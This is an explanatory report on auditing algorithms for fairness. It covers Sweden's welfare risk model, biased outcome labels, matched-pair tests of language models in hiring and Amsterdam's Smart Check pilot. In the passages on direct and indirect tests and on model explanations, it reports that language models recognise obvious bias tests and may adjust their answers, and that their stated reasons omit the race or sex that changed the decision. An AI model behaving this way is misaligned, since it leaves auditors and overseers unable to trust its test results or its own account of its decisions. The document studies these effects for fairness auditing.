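Under the Swedish definition, people have a foreign background if they or both their parents were born abroad. Among parents who had made no mistake, those of foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation as those of Swedish background. But flags were correct more often for parents of foreign background, so an agency that reported only precision (the share of flags that were correct) could have presented the model as harder on parents of Swedish background.

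Women fared worse than men on both metrics. The model wrongly flagged them more often, and its flags of women were slightly less reliable. Women did not make more mistakes than men in the random sample, so the theorems don't justify these differences. Differences in mistakes don't fully explain the other gaps either. Lighthouse Reports compared each group's share of the model's flags with its share of the mistakes in the random sample, and all four disadvantaged groups had a larger share of the flags.

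Investigations were rare, which the ratios don't show. About 977,730 people applied for the benefit in 2017, so the model selected roughly one in 200, and most parents in every group were never investigated. Because it flagged so few people, the model must also have missed nearly all the mistakes in every group, so the groups' false negative rates would have been almost identical.

The main uncertainty comes from the size of the random sample. Lighthouse Reports didn't know how many women and men had applied, so it estimated those numbers from the share of each in the sample. With only 1,047 people in the sample, a share could easily be off by three percentage points. To check whether the gaps were due to chance, the journalists recalculated them on 10,000 random resamples of the data.

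They also had neither the model nor its list of inputs, so they couldn't determine why it treated the groups differently. Because ISF released the data separately for each trait, nobody could check whether women of foreign background fared worse than other women. The figures cover 2017, and the agency refused to release newer ones.

#### The agency's own fairness test

After ISF's criticism, the agency designed a procedure to ensure equal treatment:

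1. For each group, the agency compares its share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency doesn't test that group any further.
2. If a group fails, the agency compares its share of the people selected with its share of the correct flags. The group fails again if the two shares differ by more than ten percentage points.
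3. If a group fails both steps, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency may use the model anyway.

When Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the procedure, people with a degree were the only group to fail the first step, because their share had halved. Every group passed the second step, so the agency could have used the model unchanged.

Lighthouse Reports says the first step would allow the model to select nearly four times as many women as men, which is slightly too high. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, and they fail this step if their share of the selections falls to half that, 21.97%. Women could therefore make up just over 78% of the people selected, or about 3.6 women for every man. Because more women than men apply, comparing selection rates is fairer, and by that measure the model could select women at 2.8 times the rate of men.

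This limit is still very loose, and for some groups it is even looser. A group that makes up 30% of applicants could account for almost 60% of the people selected for investigation without exceeding the limit. Its members would then be nearly 3.5 times as likely as everyone else to be investigated.

The second step has a worse flaw for small groups. Suppose the model flags 1,000 people, and 50 of them belong to a small minority. That group has 5% of the flags. If all 50 are wrong, it has none of the correct flags, but the difference is only five percentage points, so the group passes. Unreliable flags cannot make a group fail this step if it has less than a tenth of all flags.

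An agency could avoid both flaws by comparing the groups' rates directly, as auditors usually do. It could also test every group on both steps, since equal selection rates don't guarantee equally reliable flags.

#### The reply and the end of the model

The agency did not dispute the journalists' figures or method, but argued that being selected is not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also told Computer Weekly (*Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*) that applicants who are entitled to benefits receive them whether or not the system flags them.

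The investigator may well correct the model's mistake, but only after an investigation, during which the agency delays payments (Lighthouse Reports, 2024). The delay matters to a parent who has lost wages and has rent to pay. The agency also has no reason to test for equal treatment if, as it claims, selection does no harm. When the journalists asked why it runs these tests, it answered only that doing so was "appropriate".

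In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry, and its letter to the agency (*Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*) gave the Lighthouse Reports article as one of the reasons. The agency replied on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no plans to resume. IMY closed the case on 18 November for that reason, without deciding whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025).

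The agency told Computer Weekly that it stopped using the model in order to assess its compliance with the EU's AI Act. It added that employers now send it absence data, which should be fairly accurate. This may be better than a fairer model, because the agency can check whether a parent missed work instead of predicting who is likely to have made a mistake.

Försäkringskassan still uses risk profiles. Its March 2026 report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, describes one used in sickness benefit to find periods when a person received both wages and benefit. The agency is also piloting a profile aimed at the 8% of people to whom it attributes 80% of deliberate incorrect payments. Before using an AI system that could discriminate, the agency assesses it under discrimination law.

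Riksrevisionen adds that the agency screens its profiles in advance and removes or adjusts indicators that could lead to discrimination. Screening may catch an obvious indicator, such as country of birth, but it can miss proxies, and it doesn't show how many people the profile wrongly flags. Riksrevisionen examined seven Swedish agencies and found that they rarely compare outcomes between ethnic groups. Only the police had used such a comparison to look for discrimination. Several agencies were unsure which personal data they may use for such comparisons, but most had not investigated what the law allows.

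### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All these metrics treat the recorded outcome as the truth. If the record is biased, a system can have equal error rates and still discriminate.

The best-known example is a US algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019. Hospitals and insurers used it to find patients with complex medical needs and offer them extra help. The algorithm based each patient's risk score on the predicted cost of their care, and its predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

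Spending is a poor measure of illness when some patients get less care. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* explains that Black patients used fewer services even when insured. Suggested reasons include barriers to care and distrust of a health system with a history of abuse, such as the Tuskegee experiments, in which doctors deliberately left Black men with syphilis untreated.

Suppose a hospital spends $2,500 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient and $2,000 on each chronic illness of a Black patient. A white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five both cost $10,000. If the algorithm predicts $10,000 for each, an auditor who compares predicted with actual costs will find no error for either patient. But if the hospital offers help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000, a white patient with four illnesses qualifies and a Black patient with four doesn't.

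An auditor can discover this only by comparing the scores with a measure of health. Obermeyer and colleagues did so and found that removing the disparity in illness would have raised the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach*.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. It also repeats their caution that they studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. The correction shows that making an algorithm fairer doesn't always make it less accurate. The developers had chosen the wrong target, and a better one improved both fairness and accuracy.

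#### Arrests, investigations and fraud

Criminal justice data has a similar problem. Tools like COMPAS are meant to predict crime, but Kleinberg and colleagues describe the predicted outcome as a future arrest. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, more Black defendants will count as reoffenders. Some flags will then look correct because of where police made arrests, and policing may account for part of the difference in base rates.

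Welfare agencies can distort their records by investigating one group more than another. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 100 irregular claims. An agency investigates 500 people from the first group and 100 from the second, choosing at random within each, and finds about 50 irregular claims in the first and ten in the second. A model trained on records that count all the other claims as valid will estimate that the first group is five times as likely to have irregular claims, although the real rates are the same.

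Sweden's random sample avoids this distortion, but it records mistakes of any kind, including honest ones. The agency still sent the highest-scoring applicants to investigators who look for deliberate fraud. A parent who misreads a form may be as likely to receive a high score as one who lies. If immigrants make more honest mistakes because the forms are in Swedish, a model could predict mistakes accurately and still flag too many immigrants for fraud investigation.

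The agency's estimates of fraud have the same weakness. According to Lighthouse Reports, caseworkers checked a random sample of applications and found at least one day of incorrect payment in 20.2% of them. The agency then counted every application with two or more incorrect days as fraud, although nobody had investigated the parents' intentions. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a minimum of four days, the share would have been just over 6%.

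Few suspected cases led to a conviction. In 2022 the agency investigated 5,520 cases of suspected fraud in this benefit and reported 1,686 to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported the outcomes of 1,054 cases, including 166 convictions and 83 plea bargains. Convictions would also be a poor target because some fraud is hard to prove, but the gap between suspicions and convictions is wide enough that an auditor should not accept "fraud" as the label for an unexplained mistake.

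### Choosing and justifying a metric

Before choosing a metric, an auditor should check what the recorded outcome measures and who decided it. If a better measure exists for even a few hundred people, the auditor can compare the system's scores with it, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with measures of illness.

The choice of metric also depends on whom a mistake harms. The false positive rate matters most if a flag leads to an investigation or a longer sentence, and the false negative rate matters most if a flag brings help, as in the hospital example. Precision is a useful second check in both cases, particularly if staff see only the flags and rely on them. Lighthouse Reports observes that governments often prefer metrics based on how reliable the predictions are, while civil rights groups often focus on who gets investigated. An auditor should therefore be wary of a metric that the system's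 owner chose alone.

The auditor also has to estimate each group's base rate, preferably from a random sample. If the rates are equal, the theorems don't explain a gap, and the owner has to find another explanation. If they differ, the owner has to choose which gap to accept and defend that choice, as Amsterdam had to for Smart Check. The owner should write down the metric and the largest acceptable gap before seeing any results, as with the criteria in a checklist.

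Equalising error rates is not always an improvement. The Swedish agency could have equalised its false positive rates by investigating more men who had made no mistakes, but this would not have helped any women. It could also have set a higher threshold for investigating women, but treating people differently because of their sex may be illegal.

Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, warns against this kind of mechanical fix. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts concluded in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that fairness metrics can measure a difference but can't determine whether it is justified. The metrics also can't determine which population to use for comparison or what the consequences are for the people affected. In Sweden, for instance, comparing women's share of the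 flags with their share of all applicants tests something different from comparing it with their share of the mistakes. The institute recommends that a legal expert, a specialist in the field and a data scientist do the analysis together.

If a system's owners publish each group's confusion matrix and the results of a random sample, readers can calculate whichever metric they consider fairer. The Swedish agency refused to release its fairness results, saying cheats could use them to avoid detection. It did not explain how knowing the error rates for women or people born abroad would help a parent do this, and applicants can't change their birthplace to get a lower score.

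## Testing language models with matched applications

To compare a hiring tool's errors, an auditor has to know who would have done the job well, and hiring records rarely show this. A matched-pair test avoids the problem. The auditor submits the same application twice, changing only a name, a pronoun or another sign of the applicant's group. The qualifications are the same, so if the tool repeatedly favours one version, the change must be the reason.

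The test comes from field experiments on employers, whose results are a useful benchmark for software. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study, the callback gap between white-sounding and Black-sounding names was about 3.2 percentage points. A later experiment with about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies found a smaller gap. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, put it at 2.1 points, while Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, give 1.6 points after adjusting for the employer and type of job.

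### Running the test on a language model

Gao and colleagues created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, or 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each prompt described one applicant and instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to giving that applicant a phone interview. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero so that the same prompt would nearly always get the same answer.

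If both applicants in a pair get the same answer, the pair provides no evidence of a preference. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white applicant got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black applicant did in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether such an uneven split could be due to chance:

*χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)*

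Here *b* and *c* are the two counts, so the result is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84 once in 20 tries.

Because the two applications in a pair got different answers only about 6% of the time, an auditor would need roughly 1,100 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap, and 4,500 for a one-point gap. A vendor that finds no difference in 50 pairs has almost no evidence that gaps this small are absent.

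An auditor should also check that the model can infer the race and sex each application is meant to signal. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, asked each model to state the applicants' race and sex, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested their analysis by adding gaps of known size to the results. The analysis measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but it couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

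### Early experiments that disagree

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that software can measure how similar the texts are. The researchers added 120 names to 554 résumés and selected the résumés most similar to each of 571 job descriptions. The models favoured white-associated names by a statistically significant margin in 85.1% of cases and female-associated names in 11.1%. These percentages don't show how large the gaps were.

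The choice of names affected the result. One set was chosen to reflect the US population, so its white names were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as its Black men's names. Matching names by frequency differently could change which race the models favoured in most cases. Bias also appeared more often in shorter résumés, where the name makes up more of the text.

Gaebler and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. They used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of recorded interview answers. When they calculated impact ratios for the real applicants, which racial group did best depended on the cut-off, and they couldn't tell from the ratios whether the model was biased or some groups had stronger applicants. They therefore made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four racial groups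 and two sexes, and had eight chat models rate them from 1 to 5.

The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of the study, suggests that the cause is post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try to correct a model's biases.

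Differences between models don't fully explain the disagreement. GPT-3.5 favoured white and male applicants in the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues, but women and minorities in the ratings that Gaebler and colleagues collected. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which may account for some of the difference, but the tasks also differed.

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models requests for charitable aid to test whether bias depends on the task. The models rated minority claimants higher when they assessed each request separately, but ranked some minority groups lower when they compared requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring and didn't find it, so the question's format may matter more in some settings than in others.

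The direction of the bias can also depend on whether the model is deciding whom to hire or how much to pay them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were up to three times as likely to hire women as otherwise identical men, but recommended lower pay for women. In some models, women were offered about 89 cents for every dollar offered to men. An audit that counted only job offers would show a bias against men and miss the lower pay for women.

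Keita and colleagues also found a gender gap in salary estimates. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and had five mostly older models estimate a salary for each version. When the prompt told the models to consider the whole profile, every model gave men higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. However, the résumés described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". On 300 résumés, the researchers varied the name, title and pronouns separately from these descriptions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions for the rest.

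### Adding details about a real company

A model that looks fair in a simple résumé test may behave differently with an employer's actual prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple tests from earlier research and added instructions not to discriminate. Four open-source models had gaps of about two percentage points or less in these tests. They then added the company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

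These additions produced gaps of up to 12 points in interview rates, even though the instructions against discrimination were still in the prompt. With Meta's company description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Every gap that emerged favoured Black applicants over white ones, or women over men. Deleting the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

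The racial gap disappeared when the prompt had the three commercial models reason before answering, but it came back when the researchers added the top-10% instruction. An employer therefore can't assume that a fix for one prompt will work in another. If a vendor lets each client add its own company description, testing the vendor's standard prompt isn't enough.

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal activity. They found the patterns that distinguish Black from white applicants and women from men, then set them to a neutral midpoint. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points. The method requires access to the model's internals, which employers that rent a commercial model usually don't have. In one of the four models, it also lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 73.2% to 69.5%.

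### How the direction has changed

Gao and colleagues ran their test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Five of them show the range of results. Positive numbers mean that the model gave more callbacks to white applicants or to men:

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
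| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white applicants. Of the 13 newer models, seven clearly favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. The other two also favoured Black applicants, but after a correction for testing 14 models, those gaps could be due to chance. Most of the newer models also favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points in Claude 3 Haiku.

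Other studies of gender have found similar results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) evaluated 22 models on 70 professions and found a preference for women in nearly all of them. Gao and colleagues attribute the change to post-training, as Gaebler and colleagues do, but neither group tested that explanation. The comparison over time is also weaker than it looks because it includes only one model from 2023.

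A preference for Black or female applicants is still a preference based on race or sex. If software rejects a man it would have accepted under a woman's name, it has treated him worse because of his sex, and US law protects him too.

Some recent models show almost no preference. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant gap after correction. In hiring, Black applicants' average rating was 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which may be a real but tiny advantage.

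### Passing a direct test and failing an indirect one

Language models can easily recognise a test that presents identical applications under different names. Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four such applications, then asked the models in a separate session what the request was for. In 89% of cases, the models answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. When the researchers also varied the quality of the applications to disguise the test, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias.

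The models ranked the matched applications equal every time, possibly because they detected a bias test and adjusted their answers. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may just show that the models detected the similarity. Disguising the test made a clearer difference in Lukk's work. When models divided $10,000 among people asking for aid, the racial gap was $36 in obvious tests and $121 in disguised ones.

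Models can also reject a stereotype when asked about it directly and still reproduce it elsewhere. Bai and colleagues showed this in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) by adapting a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. Reaction times don't work for language models, so the researchers had the models match words with groups. *Could you be wrong* (2025) gives the example of assigning words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen" to John or Sara. Most of the models that passed explicit bias tests still produced stereotypical pairings.

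A model that assigns "kitchen" to Sara wouldn't necessarily reject her for a job. Evidence about dialect is more closely related to hiring. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compares models' statements about African Americans with their associations with African American English. According to Lukk's summary, the models' output was positive when race was explicit and highly negative when only dialect signalled it. Training on human feedback, which developers use to make models more acceptable to users, appeared to widen the difference.

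In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested the effects of names and dialect separately on 19 models. Every model was more likely to judge a person hireable when a short biography had a Black name instead of a white one, by an average of 3 percentage points. Every model was less likely to judge a person hireable when a self-introduction was in African American English instead of standard American English, by an average of 30 points. An audit that changed only the names would have shown a small advantage for Black applicants.

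Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the most visible bias. A lower score for "Lakisha" than for "Emily" is easy to spot, while a lower score for a dialect can look like a judgment about writing. The correction also seems narrow, because 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. A model could therefore favor applicants with Black names when an employer asks whom to hire, but score them lower when asked about self-discipline.

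The dialect result comes from 15 pairs of invented introductions. Many people who speak African American English at home would also write a job application in standard English. The result matters more for software that scores transcripts of recorded interviews, because an accurate transcript preserves the applicant's grammar.

Even ordinary signals of the same group can give different results. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. An auditor should test several signals, starting with those that appear in the employer's real applications.

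### What the method can miss

Keita and colleagues point out that names signal education, income and citizenship as well as race. If an auditor compares a Black name common in poor families with a white name common in rich ones, any gap in the results may partly reflect class. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) adds that people don't always perceive a distinctive name as the researcher intended. Using dozens of names per group and checking how people perceive them reduces these problems.

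Including a version of the résumé with no name can show whether having a name at all changes the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored résumés lower when they had a name, whichever group it suggested, and others scored them higher. Comparing only two named applicants would not reveal this effect.

The method's most serious gap is that it can miss discrimination through proxies. Gaebler and colleagues describe a tool that deletes names and pronouns before scoring, which would pass a name-swapping test perfectly but could still penalise applicants for other details associated with their group. When the researchers removed such information from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and the models could still infer applicants' race and sex accurately. Karvonen and Marks likewise found that models favoured applicants affiliated with historically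 Black colleges even when the résumés had no names.

A matched-pair test is good at finding disparate treatment but can miss disparate impact. If a tool deducts points for career gaps, it will treat a man and a woman with the same gap identically, even if far more women have one. The auditor needs impact ratios to find this disparity.

Many experiments also use invented or simplified résumés. Keita and colleagues used examples from a résumé-building website, with every employer's name removed. An employer can make the test more realistic by altering applications it has received, but unlike the pymetrics records, the test still won't show what happened to actual applicants.

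Reading a model's explanations is no substitute for comparing its decisions on matched applications. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's race or sex, and none of the explanations mentioned either. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched seven models for preferences that their reasoning rarely cited, and found gaps of about three to five points in hiring, favouring women and minority applicants. In a loan example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other, citing good credit.

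### Are small gaps evidence of little bias?

A small gap in a large, careful experiment is real evidence of little bias, even though critics can always suggest a more elaborate test that might reveal some. In the hiring test by Vohra and Ravikiran, shortlisting rates for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that excludes a gap of more than about half a point in either direction. Human employers had gaps of 1.6 to 3.2 points in the field experiments, even though they called back far fewer applicants. The disguised rankings also showed no significant gap, so the models' recognition of obvious tests doesn't explain the result.

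This reply is strong for the names and prompts the researchers tested, but weaker for other uses of the same models. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic applicant profiles for hiring, signalled race only through names, and kept their prompts short. The models Karvonen and Marks tested had also looked fair until the prompt included a company description. Newer models may no longer have that problem, but an employer can check by running a few thousand matched pairs through its own prompt.

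An employer that has a model rank candidates should also shuffle the list before each ranking, to spread the advantage of being listed first evenly. In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any effect of race they measured. If the employer lists applicants alphabetically, people whose surnames begin with A get that advantage every time, and such surnames are more common in some ethnic groups than in others.

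## Repeating the test in live use

A fairness test measures how a system behaves under the conditions of the test. Once the system is live, different people apply, the owner may move the threshold, staff react to the output, and mistakes start to have consequences. A gap between groups can then open even if nobody changes the model. For example, Pymetrics tested its models on earlier players of its games, but dozens of positions still showed adverse impact among real applicants.

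A change in the population alone can create a disparity that was absent when the system was tested. Suppose a welfare agency's software wrongly flags 5% of valid claims from employees and 20% of valid claims from self-employed people. In the test, 10% of both the women and the men with valid claims were self-employed, so the false positive rate was 6.5% for each group. Then a slump hits self-employed builders, and the self-employed share rises to 40% among men with valid claims but doesn't change among women. The men's false positive rate rises to 11%, while the women's stays at 6.5%.

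### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications. Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports a city adviser's figures showing that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped that the software would send fewer applications to investigators and that a larger share of those sent would contain errors.

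The model scored each application on 15 features, such as previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. It didn't use sex, nationality, age or postcode. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, any application that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation. The city chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects the score.

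*Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, lists a data protection assessment, an AI impact assessment, a security scan and an IAMA, the Dutch human rights assessment. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to use fewer features and leave out age. But in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end.

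#### The first model

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In May 2022 its analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged. These checks had no consequences for the applicants.

To judge fairness, the city divided the number of people wrongly flagged in each group by the total number of people in that group. The false positive rate divides by only the people whose applications were in order. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Its measure is also practical, because investigators need to check only the flagged applications to calculate it.

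However, the measure can hide a difference in risk. Suppose the software wrongly flags 100 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups, so both score 10%. If 800 people in the first group and 500 in the second submitted valid applications, a person with a valid application has a 12.5% chance of a flag in the first group and a 20% chance in the second.

Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

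| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with valid applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged according to the city's measure, and 70% more likely according to the false positive rate. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. The metrics conflicted in the same way for Sweden's parental benefit model.

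The gap was wider for people with a non-Western nationality. The model wrongly flagged them almost twice as often as people with a Western nationality. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

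#### Reweighting the training data

The team knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if the bias remained. It decided to change how much each past investigation counted when the model learned from it:

1. The team divided the past cases by nationality (Western or non-Western) and by whether the application had merited investigation.
2. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less.
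3. Among cases that had not, it gave Western applicants less weight and non-Western applicants more.
4. It retrained the model on the weighted cases and compared the groups again.

A version with invented numbers shows the effect:

| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, merited investigation | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |
| Western, did not | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
| Non-Western, merited investigation | 600 | 0.83 | 500 |
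| Non-Western, did not | 400 | 1.25 | 500 |

Before weighting, 40% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western cases merited investigation. Weighting brings both figures to 50%, so the data gives the model less basis for treating a feature as a warning sign just because it is common among non-Western applicants.

If past caseworkers were too quick to label migrants' applications as suspicious, the weights offset that mistake and make the data more accurate. But if the applications really did contain more errors, the model learns a false pattern from the weighted data. The city had reason to doubt the labels, since it admitted that they depended on subjective judgment.

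Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. The city stated in its Algorithm Register entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the gap between men and women remained. Full-time parents had been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting made that gap wider. The city didn't know this because it had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that the model could still discriminate against narrower groups, such as women with a migration background.

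#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model to score nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the Algorithm Register.

The gaps had reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The model sent more people for investigation than the old process, although it was meant to send fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

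The model probably flagged too many people because of its training data. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. A model trained on so many problem cases tends to overestimate risk, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. Raising it would have reduced the number of wrong flags, but the low threshold doesn't explain why they fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

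The reweighting may have overcorrected. The team chose the weights to offset a pattern in old investigations. If that pattern was weaker among the people who applied in 2023, the same weights would penalise Dutch applicants. Overcorrection doesn't readily explain the gap between women and men, which the team had not tried to change.

The investigators who checked the flags could also have affected the result. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator decides that the application didn't need investigating. If investigators became stricter or more lenient between the two tests, the number of wrong flags would change even if the model and the applicants stayed the same.

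Chance could also explain at least the 22% gap. The percentage alone isn't enough to judge this, because the answer also depends on how many applicants the model wrongly flagged. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, women would be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a fair model would produce a gap at least that wide in about 15 of every 100 such pilots. If it wrongly flagged 200 men and 244 women, the ratio would be the same, but a fair model would produce such a gap only once or twice in 100 pilots.

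The journalists' data had limits too. European privacy law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so they sent code to officials, who ran it and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that, to the newsroom's knowledge, this arrangement was the first of its kind. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it couldn't reproduce the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model differed slightly from those it had published, though the overall pattern was the same.

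Accounts also differ on what caseworkers did during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced their screening. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had no comparison to show whether caseworkers would have treated the same 1,600 people any better.

#### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, announced the end of the pilot to the council in late November 2023. Members of the team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. But the project manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

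Critics can reasonably say that the audit failed. The city had tested the model, corrected it, tested it again and announced in a public register that it was fairer than the existing process. That conclusion didn't hold when the model was first used on live applications. The audit also never covered parents, and the city discovered the problems through a pilot that harmed the applicants it wrongly flagged. The body representing those applicants was the only one that had consistently objected.

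Defenders can point out that the city found the problem itself. It ran a limited pilot, recalculated the measure it had chosen beforehand, and stopped within months. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

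The two readings concern different tests. The test before launch failed to predict what would happen, but the pilot revealed it. Calling the whole episode an auditing failure would discourage other cities from running pilots.

Stopping the model was sensible because it had no advantage in accuracy, but what the city did next is harder to defend. It went back to caseworkers, even though it had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". Women applying for welfare may be no better off than under the model.

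### Face searches in the UK's Police National Database

Amsterdam changed its model after a bad result. British police changed a threshold, then changed it back.

Police in the UK can compare the face in a picture of an unknown person, for instance from CCTV or a phone, with about 19 million photographs of people they have detained. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those above a threshold. A trained operator looks at the results and passes any likely match to an investigating officer.

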